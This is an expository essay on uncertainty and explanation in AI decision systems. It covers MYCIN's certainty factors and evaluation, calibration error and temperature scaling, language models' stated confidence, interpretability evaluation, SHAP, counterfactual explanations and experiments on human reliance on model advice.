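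Medical findings overlap in the same way. A high fever and a high white blood cell count both indicate a severe infection, partly for the same reason. MYCIN's developers wrote overlapping rules so that the program could still reach a conclusion when a test result was missing. *Major Lessons from This Work* acknowledges that when all the results were present, nothing in the system stopped it from using dependent evidence several times. The developers dealt with this by hand, combining related findings into one rule or lowering the certainty factors on overlapping rules.

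Sometimes new evidence should reverse a conclusion. Holmes remembers that an earthquake can set off his alarm, then hears on the radio that one has occurred. This makes a burglary less likely, because the earthquake explains the ringing. But in Heckerman's rules, the news report supports an earthquake with a CF of 0.9998, an earthquake supports a ringing alarm with 0.95, and a ringing alarm supports a burglary with 0.99. Applying these rules raises the CF for burglary from 0.94 to about 0.99.

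Adding a rule that an earthquake counts against a burglary doesn't solve the problem. If nobody had reported an alarm, news of an earthquake should leave Holmes's belief in a burglary unchanged, but the rule would still lower it. Heckerman prefers a *belief network*, a diagram of which facts directly influence which others, with probabilities attached. The program can use it to work out how evidence for one explanation affects belief in the other.

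### Why the advice was good anyway

Adams thought MYCIN probably avoided the problems he had identified, because its chains of reasoning were short and its hypotheses simple. He expected the certainty-factor model to do worse in many other fields.

In 1979, MYCIN developers Bill Clancey and Greg Cooper reran ten meningitis cases after rounding the certainty factors in the rules to coarser and coarser scales. With five intervals, for example, every factor became 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1.

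| Intervals between 0 and 1 | Cases with a changed list of organisms | Cases with changed treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 5 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 4 | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 3 | 5 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 2 | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Even on the coarsest scale, which allowed only 0, 0.5 and 1, the treatment stayed the same in seven cases. Because one antibiotic kills many kinds of organism, the program could misidentify the organism and still recommend a suitable drug. The developers also observed that the program usually reached a conclusion from a single rule, so it seldom needed the combination formula.

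This supports Adams's explanation, but it weakens the case for showing anyone the numbers. If the treatment barely depends on the certainty factors, good treatment is little evidence that the factors are right. A doctor who read 0.7 as a 70% chance could be badly misled about the diagnosis and still prescribe the right drug.

Certainty factors also mixed probability with importance. *Pseudomonas* is a dangerous bacterium that resists most common antibiotics, so the specialists gave it extra weight in burned patients to make sure the program would consider treating it. Chow's rule keeps the chance of an error separate from its cost, so an outsider can question either. With MYCIN, nobody could tell how much of a certainty factor reflected medical evidence and how much reflected caution. The developers later concluded that their attempt to justify the factors with probability theory was flawed,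 and that it was perhaps better to regard them as measures of importance.

### MYCIN against the doctors

Two early evaluations each found that specialists approved of about 75% of MYCIN's advice. The developers found this figure hard to interpret, according to *The Problem of Evaluation*. The specialists knew they were judging a computer and may have been stricter with it, and nobody knew what approval rating a human expert would have received.

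In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) solved both problems by hiding who had written each prescription. A doctor unfamiliar with the program chose ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital's records. MYCIN, five specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow, a junior doctor and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. Eight specialists from other institutions, who did not know that one prescriber was a program, then rated these prescriptions and the treatment each patient had received.

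| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" | Cases acceptable to most evaluators | Cases where treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Faculty specialists, average of five | 55.5% | 4.4 of 10 | 0.4 |
| Research fellow | 60% | 5 of 10 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Junior doctor | 45% | 3 of 10 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 of 10 | 3 |

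MYCIN ranked first with 52 acceptable ratings out of 80, and the best faculty member received 50. With ten cases, a difference this small is weak evidence that MYCIN was better. The study does show convincingly that the program performed at the level of specialists, at least when someone else had already examined the patient and summarised the findings.

Some of MYCIN's low ratings reflected disagreements between experts, so a score of 100% was never a realistic target. In one case MYCIN prescribed penicillin, as did four of the evaluators. The other four preferred to add a second drug until the laboratory had identified the organism, and rated penicillin alone unacceptable.

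Yu and colleagues evaluated the treatments MYCIN recommended, but they did not check whether conclusions with a certainty factor of 0.8 were right more often than those with 0.5. Their results therefore do not show whether a doctor should have trusted the numbers.

### WHY and HOW

A doctor could question MYCIN during a consultation by typing WHY or HOW. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) describes how the program recorded every goal it pursued and every rule it tried in a tree. WHY moved up the tree, from a question to the goal behind it, and HOW moved down, from a conclusion to the facts and rules that supported it.

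In one example, MYCIN prompts the doctor to say whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY. The program displays the rule it is applying. It has already established that the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative (able to live with or without oxygen). Under the rule, if the infection did not begin in hospital, there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that such an organism belongs to a certain family of gut bacteria. When the doctor types WHY again, the program shows that it is trying to determine the family in order to identify the organism.

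The doctor then asked HOW the program had established that the organism was facultative. A rule had supported this conclusion with a certainty factor of 0.8, and the alternative, that the organism cannot live with oxygen, with 0.2. The first display had listed the fact as established and left out both numbers, so the doctor could see how certain this step was only by asking the right follow-up question. When asked HOW it had established that the organism was gram-negative, the program replied that the doctor had supplied that fact.

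These explanations were accurate because the displayed rules were the ones that produced the conclusion, which is difficult to achieve with a neural network. But they showed only the rules. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, another chapter by the developers, acknowledges that MYCIN lacked the knowledge to answer other meanings of WHY, including why a rule was justified. It also reports that a team member had pointed this out by 1976.

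Doctors surveyed in the early 1980s said the most important requirement for a medical advice program was the ability to explain its reasoning. In *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (2019), Shortliffe recalls that clinicians asked for explanations less often as they grew comfortable with a tool, but still wanted them available.

### Why MYCIN never reached the ward

Hospitals never used MYCIN routinely. Its developers had planned to try it on hospital wards but never did. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* gives their reasons, most of which were unrelated to the quality of the advice.

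To use MYCIN, a doctor would have had to find a free terminal, log on and type in laboratory results that other Stanford computers already held. When the shared computer was busy, a consultation could take 30 minutes or an hour. The developers also doubted that doctors felt they needed help, since most seemed satisfied with how they chose antibiotics. Two of the project's medical experts were leaving Stanford, and money for extending the rules was hard to find. Work on the program had stopped by late 1978, and new antibiotics soon made its advice outdated. MYCIN's certainty factors reached only the second of the five stages of implementation, "built".

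MYCIN's successor, ONCOCIN, did enter limited use in Stanford's cancer clinic in May 1981. It helped doctors follow chemotherapy plans, took five to seven minutes per visit and replaced a handwritten form. Its designers initially left out reasoning under uncertainty so that they could get a system working quickly.

### From change in belief to probability

A certainty factor of 0.8 means that the evidence strongly raised belief in a conclusion, however likely the conclusion was beforehand. A confidence score of 80% from a present-day classifier is meant to be the probability that the conclusion is true, which already takes that initial likelihood into account. The probability is more useful for making a decision and easier to check, by comparing the scores with the outcomes.

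Nobody can check a certainty factor against observed frequencies without knowing the prior. If a hospital found streptococcus in 40% of the cases where MYCIN gave it a factor of 0.7, the factor might be wrong, or streptococcus might be rare at that hospital.

### Measuring calibration error

The usual measure is *expected calibration error*. An engineer sorts labelled cases into groups by the model's confidence, compares the average confidence in each group with the share of correct predictions, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Suppose a bank tests its model on 1,000 past loans:

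| Average confidence | Loans | Correct predictions | Share correct | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 110 | 55% | 5 |
| 70% | 200 | 120 | 60% | 10 |
| 80% | 300 | 195 | 65% | 15 |
| 90% | 300 | 225 | 75% | 15 |

The expected calibration error is (0.2 × 5) + (0.2 × 10) + (0.3 × 15) + (0.3 × 15) = 12 percentage points. The model is overconfident in every group, especially where its confidence is highest.

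A low calibration error doesn't make a model useful. The model above is right 65% of the time overall. If it gave every prediction a confidence of 65%, its calibration error would be zero, but the bank couldn't use those scores to decide which applications to review.

The average can also hide errors that cancel out. If a model assigns 80% confidence to its predictions for equal numbers of men and women, and is right for 90% of the men and 70% of the women, the combined group shows no gap between confidence and accuracy. A bank would have to calculate the error separately for men and women to find the problem.

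Small samples have the opposite effect and make a good model look bad. If a model correctly scores 20 loans at 80%, the observed rate will still differ from 80% by about 7 points on average, through chance alone. Two vendors' calibration errors are therefore comparable only if they come from similar numbers of cases, sorted into groups in the same way.

### Temperature scaling

In 2017, Chuan Guo and colleagues at Cornell University showed that modern neural networks were often overconfident, and that a very simple correction worked well. *Temperature scaling* divides each of the network's raw scores, z, by the same number, the temperature T, before converting them into probabilities:

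probability of answer i = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σ exp(zⱼ/T).

The sum runs over all possible answers. A temperature above 1 brings the probabilities closer together, which lowers the model's confidence, and a temperature below 1 raises it. The engineer chooses the temperature that best fits the probabilities to labelled cases the model did not see in training.

With two possible outcomes, the effect is to raise the odds to the power 1/T. A temperature of 2 takes the square root. A confidence of 80% is odds of 4 to 1, which become 2 to 1, or 67%. Applied to the bank's model, this gives:

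| Confidence before | Confidence after | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 55% | 55% |
| 70% | 60% | 60% |
| 80% | 67% | 65% |
| 90% | 75% | 75% |

The calibration error falls from 12 points to less than 1. Guo and colleagues reduced calibration error from 16.5% to 1.3% on a standard test in which a network sorts images into 100 categories.

The correction never changes a prediction, because the answer with the highest raw score stays the highest. In the two-outcome case, it doesn't change the order of the applicants either, so the risk-coverage curve stays the same. But it does change what a cut-off means. If the bank automates every decision with a confidence of at least 80%, it expects at most 20% of them to be wrong. Before the correction, 600 loans pass this test and 30% of those decisions are wrong. Afterwards none pass, and the bank learns that its model isn't good enough to meet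 that standard.

### When the population changes

The temperature is correct only for people like those in the sample the engineer used to choose it. Suppose a recession halves every applicant's odds of repaying. An applicant whose corrected probability of repaying was 75%, or odds of 3 to 1, now has odds of 1.5 to 1, or 60%. Another applicant, whose corrected probability of default was 75%, now has odds of default of 6 to 1, or 86%.

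The model has become overconfident about repayment and underconfident about default. No single temperature can correct both errors, because raising it would move both figures towards 50%, improving the estimate for the first applicant but worsening the one for the second.

Confidence can also remain too high in unfamiliar cases. A temperature of 2 reduces a confidence of 99% only to 91%, which may still be far too high for an applicant unlike anyone in the training data. In 2019, Yaniv Ovadia, Emily Fertig and colleagues tested image classifiers on increasingly blurred, noisy or otherwise distorted pictures. Temperatures chosen on clean pictures worked well for clean pictures, but calibration error grew as the distortion increased. Combinations of several separately trained networks stayed better calibrated.

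The bank can choose a new temperature once it has new outcomes, but these may take years. Until then, the old separation between evidence and prior is useful. Heckerman cites Max Henrion's argument that how often a disease causes a symptom is a fairly stable property of the disease, while the chance that someone with the symptom has the disease depends on how common the disease is. For example, a symptom with a likelihood ratio of 10 gives a probability of about 53% where one patient in ten has the disease, and about 9% where one in 100 has it.

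A lender can use the same reasoning if it knows that repayment has become less common but that good and bad borrowers still have the same characteristics as before. It can adjust every applicant's odds of repayment by the same factor, without waiting for loans to finish. If the recession has also changed which facts distinguish good borrowers from bad ones, this correction fails too, and the lender needs new outcomes.

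### Language models' stated confidence

Developers can estimate a language model's confidence by reading the probability it assigns to each possible next word, or a user can ask the model to write down how sure it is. The written figure is generated text, and nothing guarantees that it matches the internal probability.

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 found that the model's internal probabilities were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after the first stage of training, with an error of 0.7 percentage points. After further training to make the model a helpful assistant, the error was 7.4 points. The same year, Katherine Tian and colleagues found that for several models trained in this way, asking the model to state its confidence as a number gave better calibration than using its internal probabilities.

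The confidence figures that language models write still tend to be too high. Miao Xiong and colleagues found that they mostly fell between 80% and 100%, often in multiples of five. MYCIN's specialists also favoured a few round numbers, but with a language model this limits what a correction can do. If the model writes "90%" beside nearly every answer, a correction can lower all of those figures to 60%, but it does not show which answers are doubtful.

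*Humanity's Last Exam*, a test of expert-level questions that Long Phan and colleagues published in 2025, asked models to give a confidence from 0% to 100% with each answer. GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason step by step, almost always gave high confidence, even though almost all their answers were wrong. GPT-4o answered 2.7% of the questions correctly and had a calibration error of 89%, while o1 answered 8.0% correctly and had an error of 83%.

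The test exaggerates the problem, however, because it includes only questions that leading models, including these two, got wrong during screening. Even a well-calibrated model gets one in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence wrong, and it would look severely overconfident on a test made up of only those wrong answers. GPT-5, which came out after the test, answered 25.3% of the questions correctly, with a calibration error of 50%. Its average confidence was therefore no more than about 75%. If the average was near that limit, it was still roughly three times the model's accuracy.

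Studies from 2025 differ on whether step-by-step reasoning improves calibration. Dongkeun Yoon and colleagues compared reasoning models with similar models that did not reason at length, and found the reasoning models better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons. Zhiting Mei and colleagues found that reasoning models often reported confidence above 85%, particularly for wrong answers, and became more overconfident as they reasoned longer. The main findings are compatible, because reasoning models can be better calibrated than their predecessors and still be overconfident. The effect of longer reasoning is less settled and may depend on the model and the questions.

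Training can directly improve the confidence figures a model states. Reasoning models are ordinarily rewarded for a correct answer regardless of their confidence. Mehul Damani and colleagues (2025) subtracted a penalty from that reward, equal to the square of the difference between the stated confidence and the result, with a right answer counted as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A model minimizes its average penalty by stating its real chance of being right. If that chance is 70%, stating 100% gives an average penalty of 0.3, while stating 70% gives (0.7 × 0.3²) + (0.3 × 0.7²) = 0.21.

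On questions that require combining facts from several documents, this lowered the calibration error to 3%, from 37% with ordinary training, at about the same accuracy. The result, from a small model, suggests that overconfidence comes at least partly from what developers reward.

A well-calibrated confidence estimate helps only if the model acts on it. The four models that Adam Kalai and colleagues tested in 2026 answered too often even when the instructions set a penalty of nine points for a wrong answer. The models may have overestimated their chances of being right, or they may have had reasonable estimates and answered anyway. Better calibration would fix only the first problem.

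## Interpretability requirements and how to test them

A well-calibrated score shows a loan officer how likely an applicant is to repay, but not which facts the model relied on or whether the bank should rely on them. People who call for interpretable models usually want this information, but in 2017 researchers had no agreed way to tell whether a model was interpretable. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) complained that most work relied on a notion of "you'll know it when you see it". They defined an interpretable model as one that can be explained in terms people understand, and set out when interpretability is needed and how researchers should test for it.

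### Goals that nobody has fully specified

"Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning" traces the need for interpretability to *incompleteness*, meaning that people want something from a system that they haven't managed to write down as a measurable goal. A bank can measure how often its model predicts repayment correctly. It may also want the model to be fair, but it can't test for every kind of discrimination because it can't list them all. If people can see how the model reaches its answers, they can look for problems that nobody thought to test for.

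Incompleteness takes other forms too. Engineers can't test a complex machine in every situation where it might fail. A medical system designed to lower cholesterol may not account for whether patients will keep taking their medication. Sometimes two goals, such as privacy and accuracy, are each well defined, but nobody knows exactly how much of one they must give up to get more of the other.

Incompleteness differs from uncertainty. Engineers can quantify and reason about the uncertainty in a tracking system's estimate of a missile's position, but they can't do the same for a goal that is missing from the problem. Abstention and confidence disclosure therefore offer little protection against incompleteness, because both depend on the system's estimate of its own uncertainty.

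Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, describes a case where abstention and confidence disclosure would probably both fail. Rich Caruana and colleagues reported that a model for predicting which pneumonia patients would die assigned a lower risk to patients with asthma. The pattern in the records was real, because hospitals had treated these patients more aggressively. But if a hospital used the model to decide who needed urgent care, asthma patients would lose the treatment that had kept them alive. Such a model could be accurate, well calibrated and confident, so its confidence scores would give no reason to abstain. A doctor who saw that asthma lowered the predicted risk would have a good chance of spotting the problem.

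Doshi-Velez and Kim think a system can go without explanation if its mistakes have no significant consequences, or if people have studied and tested it so thoroughly in practice that they trust it despite some errors. Their examples are advertising servers, postal-code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance. Chow's cheque reader would probably qualify too. A credit model is a much weaker candidate, because a refusal can do serious harm and decades of use have not settled what counts as fair lending.

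### Three kinds of evaluation

*Application-grounded evaluation* tests an explanation with its intended users as they do the real task or part of it. For example, researchers can evaluate a system that gives homework hints by checking whether students do better on a later test. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend also measuring how much human-written explanations help with the same task. Application-grounded evaluation provides the most direct evidence that an explanation works, but it is expensive, and the results may not apply to a different task.

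*Human-grounded evaluation* uses a simpler task, often with members of the public. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from the input and an explanation, or work out what change to the input would change the output. These experiments can isolate one question, such as which explanations people understand under time pressure. But someone can correctly predict the output of a bad model, and people may prefer an explanation that misleads them.

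*Functionally grounded evaluation* measures a stand-in for interpretability, such as the number of rules in a model, without testing people. Counting rules makes sense only if earlier experiments have shown that people understand a model better when it has fewer rules.

| Evaluation | Possible test at the bank | What a good result would show |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Underwriters review real files with and without explanations | Explanations help them catch wrong decisions |
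| Human-grounded | Volunteers read an explanation and predict the model's answer on new files | People can follow how the model behaves |
| Functionally grounded | An engineer counts the rules in two equally accurate models | One model is shorter |

Doshi-Velez and Kim ask researchers to claim no more than their evaluation supports. They leave open which proxies predict success on real tasks, but propose finding out by building a large table of results, with real tasks as rows and explanation methods as columns. Researchers could then look for what similar tasks have in common, such as how much time users have or how expert they are. Filling in the table would take a lot of work, since every cell requires its own application-grounded experiment.

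### A model simple enough to read

The bank can meet an interpretability requirement by using a model that people can read in full, such as its points-based scorecard or a short list of if-then rules learned from data. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) includes a rule list that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. Otherwise it predicts no arrest.

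The program that found this list, CORELS, minimises

share of cases wrong + λ × number of rules.

The number λ is the penalty for each rule. At λ = 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. Suppose a bank's three-rule list gets 14% of past loans wrong and a six-rule list gets 12% wrong. With the penalties added, their totals are 0.17 and 0.18, so the program selects the shorter list. Someone at the bank has to choose λ, and in doing so decides how many wrong decisions to accept for a model that is easier to read.

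A readable model can still be unfair, but people can debate its fairness without first having to prove what it does. For example, anyone can see that the arrest model uses sex, and can argue about whether it should.

### Feature attribution

If the bank uses a model too complicated to read, it can divide each prediction into contributions from each fact about the applicant, which engineers call a *feature*. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a common method for doing this. SHAP uses Shapley values, which economists developed to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the people who contributed.

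Suppose a model uses only two facts about an applicant, her high debts and a missed payment, and gives her a 55% probability of repayment. The calculation starts with the model's average prediction given neither fact, one of them, or both.

| Facts included | Average predicted probability of repayment |
|---|---|
| Neither | 80% |
| High debts | 70% |
| Missed payment | 75% |
| Both | 55% |

If the debts are added first, they lower the prediction by 10 points, and the missed payment lowers it by another 15. If the missed payment is added first, it lowers the prediction by 5 points and the debts lower it by another 20. SHAP averages over the possible orders, so the debts get −15 points and the missed payment −10, which add up to the whole drop from 80% to 55%.

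For a set of features F, the general formula for the contribution of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|!] × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)].

The sum runs over every set S of the other features, f(S) is the prediction with only those features included, and the factorials count the orders in which S comes before i. Twenty features have more than a million subsets, so software usually estimates the sum from a sample.

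Lundberg and Lee prove that, within a broad class of methods, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions. The contributions must add up to the prediction, a missing feature must get zero, and a feature's contribution must not fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much as before in every combination with other features. This result is functionally grounded, so it doesn't show that a loan officer who sees "debts: −15" will make a better decision.

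The proof also lets the bank choose what to substitute for a missing fact. Suppose a model uses only income and predicts a 60% chance of repayment for low earners and 90% for high earners. Half of all applicants are low earners, so the average prediction is 75%. A low earner applies from a neighbourhood where 80% of applicants have low incomes.

When her income is left out, one version of SHAP estimates it from people in her neighbourhood. Knowing only where she lives then lowers the prediction to 66%, and averaging over both orders of adding the two features gives the neighbourhood −4.5 points and income −10.5. Another version estimates her income from all applicants, which gives the neighbourhood zero and income −15. Depending on the version, she could read that her address counted against her or that it didn't, even though the model and her application are the same. *GRANITE* (2026) identifies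 how methods fill in missing features as one of two sources of disagreement between feature-based explanations. The other is how they handle features that act in combination.

### Counterfactual explanations

A *counterfactual explanation* states a change that would have led to a different outcome. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of someone who was denied a loan with an income of £30,000 but would have got one with £45,000. They want such explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it or change a future one. None of these aims requires the applicant to know how the model works inside.

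Their method searches for altered facts x′ that are as close as possible to the applicant's real facts x but give a chosen score y′:

min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

Here f(x′) is the model's score for the altered facts. The first term penalises missing the target, and d measures how much the facts have changed. In practice, the program solves for x′ repeatedly while increasing λ, until the score is close enough to the target. (This λ is unrelated to the penalty for each rule in CORELS.) Unlike training, this process keeps the model fixed and adjusts the data.

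Wachter and colleagues make changes in dollars and years comparable by dividing each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, which is how far applicants' values typically are from the middle value. They then add up the results. This measure favours changing a few facts over changing many slightly.

Suppose our applicant, at 55%, could reach 60% by earning $6,000 more or owing $3,000 less. If the typical deviation is $12,000 for income and $2,000 for debt, the distances are 0.5 and 1.5, so the program reports the change in income. But she might find it much easier to pay off the debt. The formula measures how unusual a change is among applicants, not how hard it would be for her to make. This is a good reason to offer several counterfactuals, as Wachter and colleagues suggest.

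The outcome that the explanation targets also matters. At this bank, reaching 60% would get her a review by an underwriter, but automatic approval requires 80%. A letter that says only what would have "changed the outcome" could leave her expecting a loan.

Wachter and colleagues tried the method on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance-test score and race. With a simpler distance measure, the method produced impossible advice, including a grade average of −1.6. With their preferred measure, and race restricted to its two recorded values, it generally left earlier grades unchanged. One black student's predicted score would have been average if the student had scored 33.5 instead of 28 on the test and had been white.

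That result is evidence that the prediction depended on race. The counterfactuals for white students never changed their race, although the same network had produced their scores. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged therefore doesn't show that race was irrelevant.

The method also treats facts as independent of one another. An applicant who changes jobs to earn more will have spent less time with her current employer, which may lower her score. Wachter and colleagues reply that accurate models of cause and effect are very hard to build, and that people can use counterfactuals to check their records for errors without such models.

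### One word for several properties

Lipton objects that "interpretable" has no single meaning. It can mean that a person can work through the whole model in a reasonable time, that each part has a plain meaning even if there are too many to take in, or that researchers understand the training procedure well enough to prove that it settles on one solution. A scorecard with ten questions can have all of these properties, while a linear model with thousands of obscure inputs may have only the last. After-the-fact explanations differ from all three because they can be useful without describing how the model works.

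Even a simple model can mislead its readers. Lipton notes that vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu depending on whether the model also includes old age and weak immunity. The terminology also remains confusing. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey that Rudin co-wrote, notes that some papers with "explainability" in the title are about interpretability, and vice versa.

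Doshi-Velez and Kim accept that interpretability has no agreed formal definition, and would use experiments to find which properties help with which tasks. Lipton's objection therefore defeats a rule that requires only that a model be interpretable, but it is much weaker against a rule that underwriters, after reading an explanation, must correctly predict the model's answer on nine out of ten new files.

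A similar dispute continues over *faithfulness*, meaning whether an explanation matches what the model does. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that researchers' criteria conflict because the general requirement is incomplete until someone specifies it for a particular use. If so, a better formula alone won't settle the dispute, and whoever writes the requirement must decide which facts about the model an explanation has to get right.

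### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin would avoid after-the-fact explanations in high-stakes decisions. She argues that if an explanation matched a complicated model perfectly, a bank could use the explanation instead of the model. Any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time misrepresents it in one case in ten, and an applicant can't tell whether hers is one of those cases.

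An explanation can also reproduce a model's answers using different inputs from the model's own. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial system that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica approximated it with a simple model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may have used age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. She would call such approximations "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

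She also disputes that readable models are less accurate. On records from Broward County, Florida, the three-rule list was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Complexity also makes data-entry errors more likely. If staff enter 130 answers per form, with a 1% chance of a typing error in each, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on the same data. Readable results helped the team find and fix mistakes in the data, which improved accuracy more than changing the algorithm did.

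Rudin's argument is strongest for data like a loan application, where each entry already means something. According to Lipton, the credit-scoring company FICO used logistic regression, a relatively simple method, partly because people could interpret it. But Lipton points out that simple models may need heavily processed inputs to compete on photographs and free text, and these inputs can be as hard to understand as a neural network. Rudin replies that engineers can build some interpretability into image models without losing accuracy, but she accepts that interpretability is harder to define for images, and that readable models can take more expertise and computing time to build.

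Rudin suggests banning unreadable models for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable one exists. Her weaker alternative would make organisations report how accurate readable models are on the same task. The reporting rule seems easier to enforce. A regulator enforcing the ban would have to decide what counts as readable, which Rudin says varies by field. The reporting rule would at least make a bank try a simple model and publish an accuracy figure that others could challenge.

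### When explanations conflict

Banks can often choose between models that give the same answers. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana B, 2026) compared such models 93,510 times across 24 datasets. In 35.4% of the comparisons, SHAP ranked the features very differently for the two models, with a correlation between the rankings below 0.5, where 1 means the same order. In one illustration, two models both rate a defendant as high-risk, but the main factor is prior convictions in one explanation and age in the other.

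Models of the same type agreed much more than models of different types. A model built from decision trees can learn that high debts matter more after a missed payment, while a basic linear model can't represent that combination. The paper includes a proof that more data won't remove the difference when the real pattern contains such combinations.

These conflicts don't prove either explanation is wrong. If two models reach the same answer in different ways, faithful explanations of them should differ. Two models can also agree on every yes or no while giving different probabilities. But the reasons the applicant is given depend on which model the bank happened to choose, so she shouldn't read them as facts about why people like her fail to repay.

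Explanation methods can also disagree about a single model. Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rule of Thumb*, compare SHAP with their own method on a diabetes model that gave a 30-year-old a risk of 23.5%. SHAP shows her age raising the predicted risk, while Rule of Thumb shows her age lowering it. SHAP measures how the output changes when a feature moves from its average to her value. Rule of Thumb measures how much knowing her age should change someone's guess about the output. Both explanations can be correct, but a patient who saw only one would probably not know which of the two things it measured.

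Rule of Thumb learns from predictions the model has already made, so it needs no extra queries. By default, SHAP needs 500 queries for each explanation and LIME, another popular method, needs 5,000, which gets expensive with a commercial language model. On court judgments, Rawal and colleagues measured how well each method picked out the passages that people had marked as important. Rule of Thumb scored 0.77, SHAP 0.74, LIME 0.62 and random choice 0.47. But Weller, discussing images, had warned against judging an explanation by what people consider relevant. A model may rely on something no sensible person would mark, and a faithful explanation has to show it.

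Some researchers see disagreement between explanations as useful. *XALIGN* (2026) cites interviews in which Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues found that data scientists often encounter conflicting explanations and lack good ways to understand them. It proposes software for comparing the explanations, since their differences may reveal something about the model. This could help an engineer who has time to make the comparison, but it is little use to an applicant who receives only one explanation in a letter.

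Conflicting explanations also let a dishonest lender choose which one to give. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical bank that tells an applicant she needed a higher income, more time in her job and a smaller loan. Everything the bank tells her is true, but it withholds another true explanation, that the model would have approved her if she were a man. To prevent this, a regulator could require the bank to commit in advance to a rule for choosing explanations and to let an auditor rerun it.

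A lender could still show the explanation software a different model from the one it uses. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) concludes that deployers should use readable models, let auditors inspect the model directly, or accept that after-the-fact explanations can't certify a model as fair. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) describes a continuing debate about whether explanations of single decisions are useful, with many negative results. The evidence against these explanations is strongest where the deployer and the affected person have opposing interests, as a bank and a refused applicant do. An engineer looking for faults in her own model has no reason to choose the explanation that makes it look best.

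### Whether good performance is enough

Explanations may be unnecessary if a system has been shown to work. Weller argues that if self-driving cars pass safety tests like those for aircraft autopilots, and accidents are extremely rare, society may reasonably use them without full transparency. Engineers might save more lives by working on the cars' safety than by working on explanations. Lipton similarly warns that insisting on transparent models to win doctors' trust could hold back better health care.

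Doshi-Velez and Kim already concede much of this by exempting well-tested systems. The remaining disagreement is about which systems qualify. People agree on what a car crash is, and crashes can be counted. A bank can count defaults but not most of its mistaken refusals, so even the accuracy of its decisions is only partly tested. Testing the pneumonia model on hospital records leaves another gap, because the records can't show what happens once doctors start treating patients differently on the model's advice. Hatherley (2023), in *Data over dialogue*, adds that medical systems may damage trust and communication between doctors and patients, which better accuracy alone won't prevent.

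Where a goal is measurable, statistics may be a better check than explanations. Wachter and colleagues think large-scale statistical analysis is the best way to find systematic bias. They cite work by Nina Grgić-Hlača and colleagues in which models that relied mostly on features people considered fair became less accurate and slightly more racially biased. People who inspect a model can approve of every input but miss their combined effect.

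If a bank's model is right about 95% of applicants, a rejected applicant can't tell from that figure whether the model was wrong about her. But if a counterfactual explanation shows that she would have qualified with debts of $6,000 instead of $9,000, and she paid off $4,000 last month, she can see that her file is out of date and ask the bank to correct it.

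## Experiments on whether confidence scores and explanations help people decide

The applicant spotted an out-of-date debt in her explanation because she knew her own finances. A loan officer or doctor has to catch a model's mistakes in many cases a day, usually knowing much less about each one. Researchers have tested whether confidence scores and explanations help people catch such mistakes.

Most of the experiments compare the decisions people make alone, with a model's advice, and with the advice plus a confidence score or an explanation. Each participant usually makes decisions in all three conditions, but sometimes each group is given only one. The researchers know the right answers, so they can measure how accurate people are in each condition.

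### Overreliance and underreliance

*Overreliance* is following a model's advice when it is wrong, and *underreliance* is ignoring its advice when it is right. Suppose an underwriter and a model each judge whether 100 borrowers will repay. They agree on 70 borrowers and are correct on 60 of those. On the other 30, the model is correct on 20 and the underwriter on 10. The underwriter alone gets 70 right, and the model alone gets 80. How many they get right together depends on whose answer the underwriter chooses when they disagree.

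| What the underwriter does | Right advice followed (of 20) | Wrong advice followed (of 10) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never follows the model | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Follows it sometimes | 15 | 5 | 80 |
| Follows it more, after reading explanations | 18 | 8 | 80 |
| Always follows it | 20 | 10 | 80 |
| Always picks the right side | 20 | 0 | 90 |

In the third row, explanations reduced underreliance from five cases to two but raised overreliance from five to eight, so the underwriter trusts the model more without making better decisions.

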